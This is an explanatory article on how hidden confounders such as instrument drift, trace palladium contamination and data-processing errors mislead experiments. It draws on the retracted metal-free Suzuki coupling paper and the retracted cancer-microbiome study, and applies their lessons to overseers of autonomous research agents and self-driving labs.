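# Catching hidden confounders in claims produced by autonomous research agents

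## How a hidden confounder gets into an automated experiment

A research agent is an AI system, usually built on a large language model, that plans experiments, runs them through software or laboratory equipment and interprets the results. Its conclusions can be wrong even when every instrument works and every calculation is correct, because a confounder, something else that changed along with the factor under study, produced the result. A confounder is hidden when nobody recorded it or thought of it. The problem is a century old. *Must We Randomize Our Experiment?* (Box, 1989) traces the standard defences to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who needed valid farm trials on land where fertile plots tended to lie next to other fertile plots. In an automated laboratory, the overseer (the person, institution or separate system that must decide whether to accept the agent's claim) has to deal with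 this problem, often without having been present when the experiment ran.

### One turn of the loop

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a language-model system as an autonomous research agent if it carries out at least one stage of research and the system, not a human, selects the next action within that stage. Many such agents only write and run code, whereas a self-driving lab connects automated instruments to software that uses earlier results to choose the next experiment. *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs* (Volk and Abolhasani, 2024) reserves the term "closed-loop" for labs that run the experiment, reset the apparatus, analyse the data and pick the next experiment with no human step in between.

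The cycle is easiest to follow in Adam, a yeast genetics robot that *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge this way. Adam's software stored several competing hypotheses, each with a probability. It selected an experiment whose outcome would favour some hypotheses over others, laboratory robots carried it out, and the software interpreted the data and revised the probabilities before the next round. Eve, a successor for drug discovery, relied less on explicit hypotheses and more on searching efficiently for compounds that score well. A false reading in Adam raises the probability of a wrong hypothesis, while in Eve it raises the rank of a worthless compound.

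Current labs run this loop at too large a scale for people to watch each step. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* (2026) describes the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots mix powders, bake them and scan the products with X-rays through the night, and each result informs the next experiment. The same article reports that an OpenAI agent ran more than 36,000 reactions on equipment at the company Ginkgo Bioworks. When a rack jams or a sample spills in the A-Lab, a graduate student gets a message and can log in remotely. But a detector that slowly loses sensitivity doesn't cause a jam or spill, so the experiments continue.

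### Ammonia that probably did not come from nitrogen

Chemists would like to use electricity to make ammonia, a source of fertiliser, from nitrogen gas and water. Nitrogen molecules are very unreactive, yet from 2010 onwards laboratories reported success with a surprising range of electrodes. In *Identification and elimination of false positives in electrochemical nitrogen reduction studies*, Choi, Suryanto and colleagues (2020) reviewed 127 papers on water-based versions of the reaction. To count as reliable, a paper had to show a sufficient yield, a sound test with isotope-labelled nitrogen, and proper measurement of nitrogen oxides. None met all three conditions. The team also retested bismuth and gold-on-carbon electrodes, for which other groups had reported some of the highest rates in the field. With contaminants under control, the electrodes produced too little ammonia to measure.

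The nitrogen oxides are the most likely confounder. They collect on glassware and gloves, are present in the gas cylinder, and turn into ammonia far more readily than nitrogen does. Choi and colleagues calculated that if all the impurity in 99.999% pure nitrogen were nitrogen oxides, a flow of 100 millilitres a minute could carry enough of them to make 0.68 nanomoles of ammonia per second. Flows of this size can easily account for more ammonia than the papers commonly reported. Choi and colleagues conclude that either this contamination or the decay of nitrogen-containing electrodes probably explains every published result.

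An *effect claim* is that changing X changes Y under specified conditions, in this case that supplying nitrogen gas to the electrode at this voltage raises the amount of ammonia. A *mechanism claim* is about why this happens, for instance that the electrode breaks up nitrogen molecules and joins the atoms to hydrogen. If the cylinder also contains nitrogen oxides, ammonia can appear in every run even though the mechanism claim is false. The nitrogen oxides are the *hidden confounder* because they enter with the nitrogen and produce ammonia themselves. That ammonia is an *artifact*, a result that comes from the apparatus, materials or analysis rather than the thing under study. More specifically, it is *contamination*, an artifact caused by unintended material in a sample or by data that should not be in a dataset. Other artifacts, such as those from a drifting detector, involve no contamination.

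A plausible explanation for a result does not rule out a confounder. Choi and colleagues observe that many papers in the field add quantum-chemical calculations showing a feasible route from nitrogen to ammonia, then conclude that theory confirms experiment. Some of those calculations leave out the steps with the largest energy barriers.

### What repetition can and cannot remove

Any comparison of two conditions has three parts:

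measured difference = true effect + bias + random error

Random error changes unpredictably from one repeat to the next, while bias stays the same. The JCGM, which maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, notes that the expected value of random error is generally assumed to be zero. If each run has noise with standard deviation σ and the lab makes *n* runs per condition, the standard error of the difference (its typical random error) is σ√(2/*n*), so four times as many runs halve it. More runs don't change the true effect or the bias, so the average difference gets closer to the sum of the two. *Impact of measurement noise, experimental design, and estimation methods* (2018) compared one, three and six replicates in simulations of cell-signalling networks and found that more replicates improved precision but not accuracy.

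Suppose a lab compares conditions A and B, and the true effect is zero. The robot runs all of A in the morning and all of B in the afternoon, while the instrument's reading rises steadily by 5% over the day. The morning runs then read 1.25% too high on average and the afternoon runs 3.75% too high, so B appears to beat A by 2.5%. Suppose also that the noise between runs has a standard deviation of 4%. With 10 runs per condition, the standard error of the difference is 4 × √(2/10), or about 1.8%, so the false difference is 1.4 standard errors, which most analysts would dismiss. With 100 runs per condition, the standard error falls to about 0.57%, and the same false difference is 4.4 standard errors. Noise alone would produce a gap that large about once in 100,000 tries. The result is the same whether the lab fits the extra runs into one day or repeats the original schedule for ten days with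 the same drift. Robots make larger experiments easier to run, which makes this kind of false difference more likely to pass for a real effect.

Drift of this kind is common. The Analytical Methods Committee's *Experimental design and optimisation (2)* (2006), a two-page brief from the Royal Society of Chemistry, lists rooms that warm up during the day, detectors that change sensitivity, solutions that absorb carbon dioxide from the air and small differences in reagent impurities. In one of Volk and Abolhasani's reactors, a starting material spoiled within two days, although the machine could run for a month with fresh supplies. Purely computational experiments have similar problems. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) lists processors that slow down as they heat up and competition for graphics chips, and warns against running every baseline trial in the morning and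 every trial of the new method in the afternoon.

In *Improved Quality in Aerospace Testing Through the Modern Design of Experiments*, DeLoach (2000) also found systematic shifts in wind-tunnel readings at NASA's Langley Research Center over periods as short as five to ten minutes. He worked through an example of how run order alone changes an answer. An engineer wants to know the effect of moving an aileron, a control surface on the wing, and takes four measurements, one for each combination of low or high aileron and low or high flap. The true average effect is 21 units. Changing the aileron means stopping the tunnel, so the engineer does both low-aileron runs on day one and both high-aileron runs on day two. Overnight the force balance shifts and reads 5 units low, so the measured effect is 16. If each day had contained one low-aileron and one high-aileron run, with the flap settings swapped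 between days, the shift would have cancelled and the measured effect would have been 21. But the engineer could not then separate the overnight shift from any interaction between aileron and flap.

Wind-tunnel crews group their runs in the way that collects data fastest. A scheduler for a laboratory robot can save time in the same way, by finishing all the runs at one temperature before heating the furnace again.

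### Shuffling the runs

In the drift example, the solution is to randomise the order of the runs, since repeating them in the same order would not reduce the bias. A and B then each get a mixture of early and late runs. The drift is still there, but on average it favours neither condition. Any one random order still leaves a little imbalance, but like other random error, this can favour either condition and shrinks as runs accumulate.

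Running A and B in adjacent pairs, with a coin toss to decide which goes first in each pair, works better still. Statisticians call this blocking. *On the importance of block randomisation when designing proteomics experiments* (2020) describes the scheme for 20 subjects, ten on treatment and ten on placebo, whose proteins are all measured on one machine that drifts. The table shows the effect of the 5% drift under each of the three orders.

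| Run order | Runs per condition | Drift left in the difference | Standard error from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All A, then all B | 10 | 2.5%, always favouring B | 1.8% |
| All A, then all B | 100 | 2.5%, always favouring B | 0.57% |
| Fully random | 10 | typically 0.7%, either way | 1.8% |
| Fully random | 100 | typically 0.2%, either way | 0.57% |
| Random within pairs | 10 | typically 0.08%, either way | 1.8% |
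| Random within pairs | 100 | under 0.01%, either way | 0.57% |

The Analytical Methods Committee shows how full randomisation can go wrong by chance. In its example, three solvents are each run four times over four days, and one random draw puts all four runs of solvent B on the middle two days. Running each solvent once a day avoids this and makes the test more sensitive. In the committee's twelve illustrative measurements, an analysis that accounts for the day detects a difference between solvents at the usual 5% level, but one that ignores the day does not.

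Box advised always randomising the run order when doing so only slightly complicates the experiment. If randomising was very difficult, he allowed skipping it when there was an honest case that the process would hold steady, and advised against running the experiment at all if the process was too unstable for that. A robot working through a list of samples can usually randomise their order with one line of code, though furnaces and long washing steps can make this slow.

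### When the software picks the next run

So far we have assumed that a person sets the schedule. A self-driving lab sets its own as it runs, and the result can resemble the morning-and-afternoon design without anyone intending it. Suppose the optimiser, the software that picks each new experiment to try to raise a score, tests recipes from across the range in the morning and variations of the few that looked best in the afternoon. Under the same 5% drift, the afternoon's recipes score 2.5% higher on average even if every recipe is equally good, and the lab's record shows the increase as progress.

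Random noise does less lasting harm than a hidden confounder, because a recipe that scored well by luck tends to score lower when the lab repeats it. If the high score came from a contaminated bottle, the recipe scores well again, which raises the optimiser's estimate and leads it to run more experiments on similar recipes. Each score is the sum of a true value and a bias, and a search for high scores will follow an increase in either one. An optimiser that tries thousands of recipes is quite likely to come across an impurity that raises the score, even though nature is not trying to deceive the experimenter, which King counts among the advantages of science for AI.

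Repeating the winning condition on the same robot is therefore a weak check. Volk and Abolhasani advise against running the repeats back to back, since that can introduce bias, and recommend alternating them with randomly chosen conditions. This gives a fairer estimate of the spread. But if the repeats all use the same stock solution, detector calibration and analysis code, they share any bias from those sources, so an artifact would also produce close agreement.

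### Which check exposes which confounder

A *negative control* is a run without the claimed cause, so any signal must come from something else. For the ammonia reaction, argon replaces nitrogen. Choi and colleagues found that a fresh electrode of nitrogen-containing carbon made ammonia under argon, evidently from its own material, and made no measurable amount under nitrogen once that source was depleted. But switching to argon also removes any impurities in the nitrogen cylinder, so a clean result under argon does not rule them out. Isotope-labelled nitrogen does not rule them out by itself either, because the labelled gas can contain up to 0.1% labelled nitrogen oxides. *Lithium-mediated electrochemical nitrogen reduction* (2021), which studies a version of the reaction that does work, adds a run that keeps the nitrogen but leaves out the lithium the process needs. Its controls produced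 at most 0.3 micrograms of ammonia, compared with more than 110 in the full reaction.

The control must also respond to the confounder as strongly as the main test does. *Chasing Red Herrings* (Gerstberger, Berger and colleagues, 2024) traced promising hits in a Boehringer Ingelheim screen for cancer drugs to metal left over from synthesis. Disturbing the control assay took about eight times as much of that metal as disturbing the main one, so contaminated compounds looked selective.

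A *positive control* is a run with a known real effect, which shows that the method could have detected one. It exposes problems that hide a true effect, such as dead reagents and insensitive detectors, but does little against a confounder that adds a false signal. *Zinc and Iron Homeostasis* (2019) screened 1,200 compounds for antifungal drugs and put both kinds of control on every plate, using solvent alone for one and a compound known to switch on the signal for the other. Both controls could give the expected results even if an impurity in one of the screened compounds produced a false hit.

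A *blank* is a measurement run without a sample to find the background from solvents, containers and the instrument. It cannot reveal anything that comes in with the sample or changes after the blank is run. Because the background can change later, Choi and colleagues want a fresh analysis of every new gas cylinder, whatever purity the supplier states.

*Randomisation* assigns the order or position of runs by chance. It protects against anything that varies with time or place, including factors nobody has thought of. No other check on this list does this with so little effort. Randomisation does not protect against a factor tied to the condition itself. If the bottle of reagent for condition B is contaminated, every B run uses contaminated reagent, regardless of the run order.

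*Independent replication* means that another team gathers its own data on the same question, with its own equipment and materials and preferably a different method of measurement. It exposes confounders specific to one laboratory, which can be large. *Construction of a Calibration Curve for Lycopene on a Liquid-Handling Platform* (2024) points to studies in synthetic biology where participants followed identical methods and got markedly different outcomes. Within a single lab, the nearest substitute is to remake the material, and Choi and colleagues ask for at least three independently prepared samples rather than three measurements of one sample. Replication cannot expose a confounder that both teams share. For example, commercial nitrogen contains some nitrogen oxides even at the highest grades, so a second laboratory that buys the same grade and doesn't measure them may well find the same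 ammonia.

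## The metal-free Suzuki reaction that contained palladium

A shared recipe can spread a confounder between laboratories, as a shared grade of nitrogen can. In 2021, chemists in several countries followed the published instructions for a new catalyst and reproduced the results, then found that the supposed catalyst did nothing.

The catalyst was for the Suzuki reaction, also known as the Suzuki–Miyaura coupling, which links two ring-shaped carbon fragments with a new carbon–carbon bond. One fragment starts with a halogen atom such as bromine, the other with a boron group. Medicinal chemists now make more than 60% of their carbon–carbon bonds this way (Krämer, 2021, *Amine might end palladium’s reign over classic cross coupling reaction*). The reaction normally needs palladium. A palladium atom inserts itself between the carbon and the halogen, picks up the second fragment from the boron,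 joins the two, and can then repeat the cycle. Chemists would like to avoid palladium because it is expensive and toxic. But since each atom can be reused many times, a very small amount may be enough to run the reaction, which makes it hard to prove that a reaction works without any.

### The claim and the evidence for it

On 18 January 2021 *Nature Catalysis* published a paper by Hua-Jian Xu, Hai-Zhu Yu and colleagues, most of them at Hefei University of Technology in China. They reported that an amine, a type of nitrogen-containing organic compound, catalysed the Suzuki reaction without any metal, with yields of up to 93%. The NNNS Chemistry blog's *Organocatalytic Suzuki* (2021) went through their evidence eleven days later. Calculations suggested that the amine helps potassium carbonate, also in the flask, to pull the carbon fragment off the boron, and that the fragment then sits next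 to potassium until it couples. Experiments supported this account. Adding a chemical that traps free radicals made no difference, isotope labelling counted against another rival mechanism, and the reaction failed when sodium carbonate replaced potassium carbonate.

The team also tested for palladium in three ways. They used ICP-MS, which turns a sample dissolved in liquid, usually acid, into charged atoms and counts them by mass, and found less than one part per billion. They treated the amine with a scavenger, a solid that binds palladium, and the amine worked as well as before. They also added up to 10 parts per million of palladium, nickel and iron, and the reaction went no faster.

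However, the team's published procedure showed that they had made the amine itself with a palladium catalyst, and chemists on Twitter soon pointed this out. According to an account reproduced by Chemjobber (2022, *C&EN*), the few early mentions had grown into widespread disbelief by 27 January. Robin Bedford, a catalysis chemist at the University of Bristol, recalled thinking "Here we go again".

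In 2003 Nicholas Leadbeater's group reported a Suzuki reaction that ran without added metal. Their analysis could detect palladium down to 0.1 parts per million and found none. Two years later the group used a more sensitive instrument and found 20 to 50 parts per billion of palladium in the sodium carbonate solution. *Catalytic Impurities in Organometallic Reactions* (Albritton, 2024), a set of seminar slides, collects this and many similar cases.

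### Making the amine without palladium

A group led by Zoltán Novák at Eötvös Loránd University in Budapest had results within seven weeks and later published them in *Revisiting the amine-catalysed cross-coupling* (Novák, Adamik and colleagues, 2021). The group made the amine in three ways and tried each batch in the same coupling. According to the NNNS Chemistry blog's *Organocatalytic Suzuki update* (2021), the original recipe left 512 milligrams of palladium per kilogram of amine and gave a 98% yield. A recipe with a third as much of a different palladium catalyst left 10 milligrams per kilogram and gave a 93% yield. The amine made without palladium gave no product.

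Only the batch with no palladium showed that palladium affected the yield. From the first batch to the second, the palladium content fell about fiftyfold and the yield hardly changed, so those two batches alone would have wrongly suggested that palladium doesn't matter. The yield at the end of a reaction cannot exceed 100%, and if both batches contain enough palladium to use up nearly all the starting material, their final yields will be nearly the same.

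Bedford assembled a larger team from Bristol, Durham, Moscow and Merck in Darmstadt. They first repeated the original work. Yale Scientific's *This Metal-Free Reaction Contains… Metal* reports that their numbers came within one or two percent of the published ones, which is unusual in synthetic chemistry. The team then compared amine from different sources in matched couplings (Avanthay, Bedford and colleagues, 2021, *Identifying palladium culprits in amine catalysis*). The table gives five of them.

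| Coupling | Amine made by the original route | Same route, but heated with boronic acid and base before purification | Amine made with copper instead of palladium |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | over 99% | none | none |
| B | 98% | not run | none |
| C | 55% | 4% | none |
| D | 49% | none | none |
| E | 27% | 16% | none |

In coupling B both samples were blinded, so the chemist running the reaction did not know how the amine had been made. The middle column shows the effect of first reacting the crude amine with the Suzuki ingredients, which should use up a reactive impurity but leave a true catalyst intact. Most of the activity disappeared after this step.

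The copper route makes the amine without palladium, so it can separate the effects of the two in a way the original controls could not. Leaving the amine out of the flask would also have removed the palladium that came with it. The scavenger only works if it can bind the palladium, and ICP-MS only works if the acid can break down the palladium compound. Testing the copper-route amine requires neither assumption.

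The team had several results against the possibility that copper left over from the new route had poisoned a genuine amine catalyst. Amine made with iron was also inactive. So was amine from the original palladium route once the team had purified it by recrystallisation, and an X-ray structure confirmed that the crystals were the right compound. A different palladium catalyst also gave inactive amine, in a better yield of 89%. The effect therefore required palladium in a form that stayed with the amine, and using palladium somewhere in the synthesis was not enough to cause it.

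### Finding the palladium

The original recipe uses palladium bound to tricyclohexylphosphine, a bulky phosphorus compound. During the synthesis, some of the palladium inserts into one of the starting materials and forms a stable complex with two of these phosphines attached. Chemists normally purify a product like this amine by column chromatography, washing the mixture through silica and collecting its components as they come out at different times. The palladium complex comes out just before the amine, so some of it ends up in the same flask. Some of the complex also exchanges its bromine for chlorine on the column, apparently from the silica, and the chlorine version is the more active catalyst at low concentrations.

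Avanthay and colleagues isolated the palladium complexes and tested them without any amine. At 0.04 mol%, or four palladium atoms for every 10,000 molecules of starting material, the bromine version gave a 95% yield and the chlorine version 87%. At a tenth of that amount, the yields were 17% and 76%. Palladium could therefore catalyze the reaction without the amine, which had failed to catalyze it alone when prepared using copper.

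The complexes also explain why the original analysis missed the metal. The chlorine version survived concentrated hydrochloric acid and an hour and a half of ultrasound, and broke down only after four hours in the acid at 60 °C. With a harsher digestion, ICP-MS found 7,500 micrograms of palladium per gram of amine, whereas the original analysis had reported under one part per billion. That is nearly half of the palladium used in the synthesis. If all of it was in these complexes, they made up about 6% of the powder by weight.

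Based on the molecular weights, 7,500 micrograms per gram is about 2.1 palladium atoms for every 100 amine molecules. A reaction with 1 mol% of amine would therefore contain about 0.021 mol% of palladium, which is between the two amounts of pure complex that the team tested. With 1 mol% of the contaminated amine, the reaction gave 78%, about what one would expect from the palladium alone.

The team removed the metal from one sample by electrolysis, which plates dissolved metals onto an electrode. X-ray analysis found palladium on an electrode used this way. The treated amine then gave no product, even at five times the amount that had given 78% before. This test complements the one with the copper-made amine because the treated and untreated amine share the same history up to the treatment. The scavenger result was only partly right. After two 16-hour treatments the amine still worked, but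 much more slowly, so the scavenger was removing some of the palladium.

Kazunori Koide's group at the University of Pittsburgh found that the rate of coupling correlated with the amount of palladium in the amine. They measured the palladium by its ability to turn a non-fluorescent compound into a fluorescent one. Williams, Wanner and Koide develop this method further in *Catalysis-Based Fluorometric Method for Trace Palladium Detection with Improved Convenience*. When the group supplied palladium acetate as the catalyst, the amine had a negligible effect. Another impurity that accompanies palladium could still explain the correlation across samples, but the isolated complexes make that unlikely.

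### The retraction

*Nature Catalysis* attached a warning to the paper on 8 March and published three critical letters on 2 December, and the retraction followed on 8 December. Retraction Watch's *‘Highly professional, but the process seems to take a long time’* (2021) reproduces the notice, in which the Hefei team describe their own experiments, which confirmed the criticism. Stable palladium complexes had formed during the synthesis, chromatography had not fully removed them, and the ICP-MS procedure had not fully digested them.

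By then another group had used the amine to make porous polymers, in a paper that described the synthesis as metal-free. In *Retraction*, Liu, Jin and Tan (2021) withdrew that paper on 30 November because they could no longer rule out an effect of residual palladium.

Matthew Kitching of Durham, who worked on the Bristol-led study, told Retraction Watch that the Hefei team's controls were sensible but could give false negatives. The yields the team reported were correct. Adding their powder to the flask did make the fragments couple, and other laboratories could repeat the result. The mistake was to treat the powder as pure amine. Researchers outside the team ran all of the decisive checks, and the most important one required only making the amine a different way.

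### How little palladium is enough?

An overseer judging whether a contaminant could explain a result needs to know how much of the contaminant the result would require. For a catalyst, this is a short calculation using the turnover number, which Horbaczewskyj and Fairlamb (2022) define in *Pd-Catalyzed Cross-Couplings* as the moles of starting material converted to product divided by the moles of catalyst.

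Suppose a reaction gives a 90% yield and contains 10 parts per million of palladium, counted in moles against the starting material. For every million molecules of starting material there are 10 palladium atoms and 900,000 molecules of product, so

turnover number = 900,000 / 10 = 90,000

For 10 parts per million of palladium to give a 90% yield, each atom has to go through the cycle 90,000 times. In everyday practice, a chemist who uses 1 mol% of palladium cannot get more than 100 turnovers. The smallest amount of catalyst in the 97 Suzuki reactions that Horbaczewskyj and Fairlamb surveyed was 0.0013 mol%, or 13 parts per million, which allows at most about 77,000 turnovers. These limits mostly reflect how much catalyst chemists chose to add, rather than how long palladium can keep working. The same review includes a related coupling that used one part per million, which allows up to a million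 turnovers. In Leadbeater's supposedly metal-free reaction, the palladium in the sodium carbonate must have turned over more than a million times. So 10 parts per million could well account for a 90% yield, and in favourable conditions one part per million might too.

With 0.021 mol% of palladium from the contaminated amine and a 78% yield, each palladium atom needed to turn over only about 3,700 times. The isolated chlorine complex reached 19,000 turnovers at its lower concentration.

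The calculation also shows how much the original claim depended on one measurement. If the flask had contained less than one part per billion of palladium by moles, a 90% yield would have required at least 900 million turnovers per palladium atom, and the Hefei team would have had a strong case that palladium was not responsible.

"Parts per million" can easily cause confusion because it may refer to weight, to moles of starting material or to all the molecules in the flask, including solvent. The reaction with 13 parts per million of palladium relative to its starting material had 0.063 parts per million relative to everything in the flask, about 200 times less. An overseer who compares a measured impurity with a published turnover number has to convert both to the same basis first.

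### Testing for a trace contaminant

The best test is to make the material by an independent route that never involves the suspected contaminant, even in the production of purchased ingredients, which has to be traced partly through records. This test works whatever form the contaminant takes and doesn't need an instrument that can detect it. If the new material is inactive, it is worth adding a little of the suspected contaminant back, because if the reaction then starts, nothing in the new material was blocking it.

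Deliberate addition is also a way to measure how much each ingredient contributes. At low concentrations, a simple model of the reaction rate is

rate = *a* × amine + *p* × palladium

Plotting the reaction rate against the amount of palladium, with the amine held constant, separates their effects. The slope of the line is the effect of palladium, and its height at zero palladium is the effect of the amine. If the amine does nothing, the line passes through zero. This requires starting with a reaction free of palladium, which the Hefei team did not have. If their amine was like the sample with 7,500 micrograms of palladium per gram, a reaction with 1 mol% of it already contained about 210 parts per million of palladium. Adding another 10 parts per million on the same basis would have raised the total by only 5%, and a change in rate that small is easy to miss.

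The added contaminant should also be in the right chemical form. Koide's group found that palladium acetate became a worse catalyst when they added the phosphine from the original recipe, so a simple palladium salt may behave quite differently from the complexes in the amine. The doses should cover a wide range as well. When Gonda, Tolnai and Novák re-examined a supposedly copper-catalysed reaction in 2010, they tested palladium from one to 10,000 parts per billion in tenfold steps, as Albritton shows.

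A third option is to remove or poison the suspected contaminant, for example with a scavenger. If the reaction stops, that is fairly good evidence against the original claim, provided the treatment has not damaged the supposed catalyst. If the reaction continues, the test means little without a positive control showing that the same treatment can stop a reaction catalyzed by the contaminant. The Hefei team would have needed to run this control with the phosphine complexes, which nobody had yet identified, so it is safer to use several removal methods that work in different ways. Measuring the rate as well as the final yield also helps, because removing 90% of a very active contaminant can leave the yield almost unchanged.

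Chemical analysis comes last because it is only convincing if it can detect less palladium than would cause the effect. If *Y* is the yield as a fraction and *T* is the highest plausible turnover number, the smallest amount of palladium that could explain the result is *Y*/*T* moles per mole of starting material. For a 90% yield and a million turnovers, this is 0.9 parts per million. The concentration needed in each ingredient depends on how much of it goes into the flask. If all the palladium came from the amine, used at 5 mol%, the amine would need to contain about 6 micrograms per gram. If it all came from potassium carbonate, used at two moles per mole of starting material, about 0.35 micrograms per gram would be enough. Since several ingredients can each contribute a little, the analysis should be able to detect perhaps a tenth of these concentrations.

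By this standard, Leadbeater's first instrument was not sensitive enough. The Hefei team's was nominally thousands of times more sensitive than necessary, but their problem was recovery, the fraction of the metal in a sample that reaches the detector. The usual check is to add a known amount of the contaminant to a sample and see whether the instrument detects it. Here too, the contaminant has to be in the form that is hardest to recover, because an easily dissolved palladium salt would have been detected even though the complexes were not.

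Analysing each reagent separately may not be enough either. Albritton describes a 2024 study of a reaction that appeared to need no catalyst and still worked with new glassware and high-purity reagents. The chemists found no significant metal in the individual reagents, but they detected iron and copper after combining the reagents in the reaction vessel, and traces of iron reproduced the activity.

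Bedford's group later had to meet these standards for a claim of its own. *The iron-catalysed Suzuki coupling of aryl chlorides* (Rowsell, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) reports a Suzuki reaction catalysed by iron. Iron bromide of 98% and 99.995% purity gave almost identical results, which makes it unlikely that an impurity in the iron was the real catalyst. After a thorough digestion, the group found one to two parts per million of palladium in the reaction mixtures, nearly all of it from other ingredients. But a mixture without iron contained three parts per million and produced only a trace of product. The group only had to show that the palladium present was not enough on its own, not that there was none. Palladium and iron could still be working together, and testing this would require varying the palladium while keeping the iron constant.

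Rowsell and colleagues also found that palladium was unevenly spread through the iron salts. Repeated measurements of one bottle ranged from 23 to 200 parts per billion, and 10-milligram samples varied more than 100-milligram samples. A single small sample could therefore make a contaminated bottle look clean.

### Stir bars and copper

Palladium can also come from equipment. Chemists usually stir reactions with a stir bar, a small magnet coated in PTFE (the polymer used in non-stick pans), and reuse each one many times. Valentine Ananikov's group at the Zelinsky Institute in Moscow collected 60 used stir bars from laboratories there. Lab Manager's *Magnetic Stir Bars Carry 'Memory' from Previous Flasks and Tubes* reports that only one was free of contamination. According to ChemistryViews, a new bar picked up palladium in a single reaction. The group then ran Suzuki reactions without adding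 a catalyst. ACS Axial's *Stir bar contamination may inadvertently catalyze reactions* reports that several gave substantial product with a used bar, one of them as much as with the proper catalyst, and that none gave any with a new bar. Other PTFE-coated equipment could have the same problem, including parts that an automated laboratory reuses for thousands of reactions.

Other metals cause similar mistakes. Buchwald and Bolm (2009), in *On the Role of Metal Contaminants in Catalyses with FeCl3*, warned that some couplings credited to iron chloride can come from traces of copper. The NNNS Chemistry blog's *Its the contaminants, stupid!* (2009) reports yields of 10 to 30% with iron chloride of more than 99.99% purity and 70 to 90% with the ordinary grade. Adding parts per million of copper oxide to the purer grade brought the yield back up. Comparing two grades is an easy first test, but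 it only helps if the contaminant comes in with the ingredient whose grade changes. *Trace Palladium and Copper as Hidden Catalysts in Cross-Coupling Reactions*, a review by Mohapatra, Behera and colleagues (2026), covers cases for both metals at levels down to parts per trillion.

Cleaning the equipment can create a new confounder. Many laboratories wash their stir bars in aqua regia, a mixture of nitric and hydrochloric acid that dissolves palladium. In *Hydrogen evolution from a spurious source*, Litts and Jain were using light and a molybdenum oxide catalyst to make hydrogen, and got about as much without the catalyst. They traced the hydrogen to the washed stir bars, where acid had seeped through cracks in the coating and was reacting with the iron inside. Even pure water at 70 °C gave off hydrogen with these bars, but it gave off none with new, unwashed ones.

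## Cancer signals found in contaminated sequencing data

The palladium in the Suzuki case was in the flask, so chemists could expose it by making the amine another way. A confounder can also enter later, during data processing. Rerunning the same code on the same files then reproduces the wrong answer.

*Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (Poore, Kopylova and colleagues, March 2020) reported that machine learning could tell types of cancer apart from traces of microbial DNA and RNA. The team used 18,116 samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive of sequence data from human tumours, normal tissue and blood, covering 33 types of cancer. The method worked on blood samples even from patients with stage I or II cancer, which raised hopes of a blood test. The team knew that contamination was a risk, and its strictest filter discarded up to 92.3%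 of the sequence data. According to Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (2024), the paper was key to the founding of the company Micronoma and had 610 citations by the time *Nature* retracted it on 26 June 2024.

### Human DNA counted as bacteria

Sequencing machines read DNA in short fragments called reads, and nearly all the reads from a tumour sample are human. Poore and colleagues looked for microbial ones among the reads that the archive's software had failed to match to the human genome. They compared these with about 60,000 microbial genomes using Kraken, a program that assigns a read to a microbe when the two share an exact stretch of at least 31 bases.

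Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, found that this procedure had mistaken large amounts of human DNA for bacterial DNA. The group included Steven Salzberg of Johns Hopkins University, whose laboratory had helped develop Kraken. When they matched the leftover reads against a newer and more complete human genome, they found between 1.4 and 3.3 million human reads per sample, depending on the type of cancer. Many of the bacterial genomes in the database were unfinished drafts that contained pieces of human DNA labelled as bacterial. The database did not include the human genome, so a leftover human read had no correct match, and the procedure could assign it to any bacterial genome that contained the same piece of human sequence.

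*Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* (Ge, Lu and colleagues, 2024) explains that the human sequences most often found in bacterial genomes are repeats, which occur in very many copies throughout human DNA. A single repeat mislabelled as bacterial can therefore match tens or even hundreds of thousands of reads from one tumour.

Gihawi and colleagues repeated the counts with a database that contained only finished bacterial genomes and the human genome. The table compares their counts with the original ones for bladder samples.

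| Microbe | Samples | Reads in the 2020 paper | Reads in the reanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Streptococcus* | one tumour | 327,985 | 1 |
| *Waddlia* | the same tumour | 20,673 | 0 |
| *Streptococcus* | average of 156 | 560,000 | 36 |
| *Mycobacterium* | average of 156 | 411,000 | 6 |
| *Staphylococcus* | average of 156 | 241,000 | 266 |

They then reproduced the error on purpose. Using the tumour from the first row, they ran Kraken with a database of 10,270 *Streptococcus* genomes, including drafts, and no human genome. It assigned 1,434,287 pairs of reads to *Streptococcus*, and 98.1% of the reads matched human DNA. Adding the human genome to the database cut the count to 10,792, which leaves little doubt about the cause of the error.

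Inflated counts alone do not explain how a model could tell one cancer from another. If human reads leaked into every sample in the same way, every type of cancer would show about the same false bacteria. But the number of leftover human reads depends on how deeply a laboratory sequenced the sample and which version of the human genome the archive used to filter it, and both varied between samples.

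### Different values for the same zero

The samples came from many hospitals and several sequencing centres, so there were technical differences between batches (groups of samples handled together). To remove these differences, Poore and colleagues normalised the counts with a method called Voom-SNM. It puts the counts on a logarithmic scale, estimates how much of the variation comes from unwanted factors such as the sequencing centre, and subtracts that part while trying to preserve differences linked to a chosen biological variable. The team trained its models on the normalised values.

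Gihawi and colleagues compared the normalised values with the raw counts. The most important feature for recognising adrenocortical carcinoma, a cancer of the adrenal gland, was *Hepandensovirus*, a shrimp virus. In the raw data, only one of the 17,625 samples contained any reads from the virus, and it had two. All 79 adrenocortical carcinoma samples had a raw count of zero. After normalisation, 71 of them had the value 3.078874655, and only 77 other samples in the whole set had a value that low or lower. A model could therefore recognise most of these tumours from that value alone.

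A toy example shows how a transformation can do this. It uses four samples and a virus that none of them contains. The software adds 1 to each count, because the logarithm of zero is undefined, and then divides by the number of reads in millions to adjust for sequencing depth. One version divides by the sample's own total, and the other by the average total for that type of cancer.

| Sample | Cancer | Virus reads | Total reads (millions) | Divided by own total | Divided by cancer's average |
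|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | A | 0 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | B | 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 4 | B | 0 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

No single cutoff separates A from B when the transformation uses the sample's own total. When it uses the cancer's average instead, the rule "above 0.4 means A" classifies all four samples correctly, even though none contains the virus. The transformation used the label to calculate the value, so the model can recover the label from the value.

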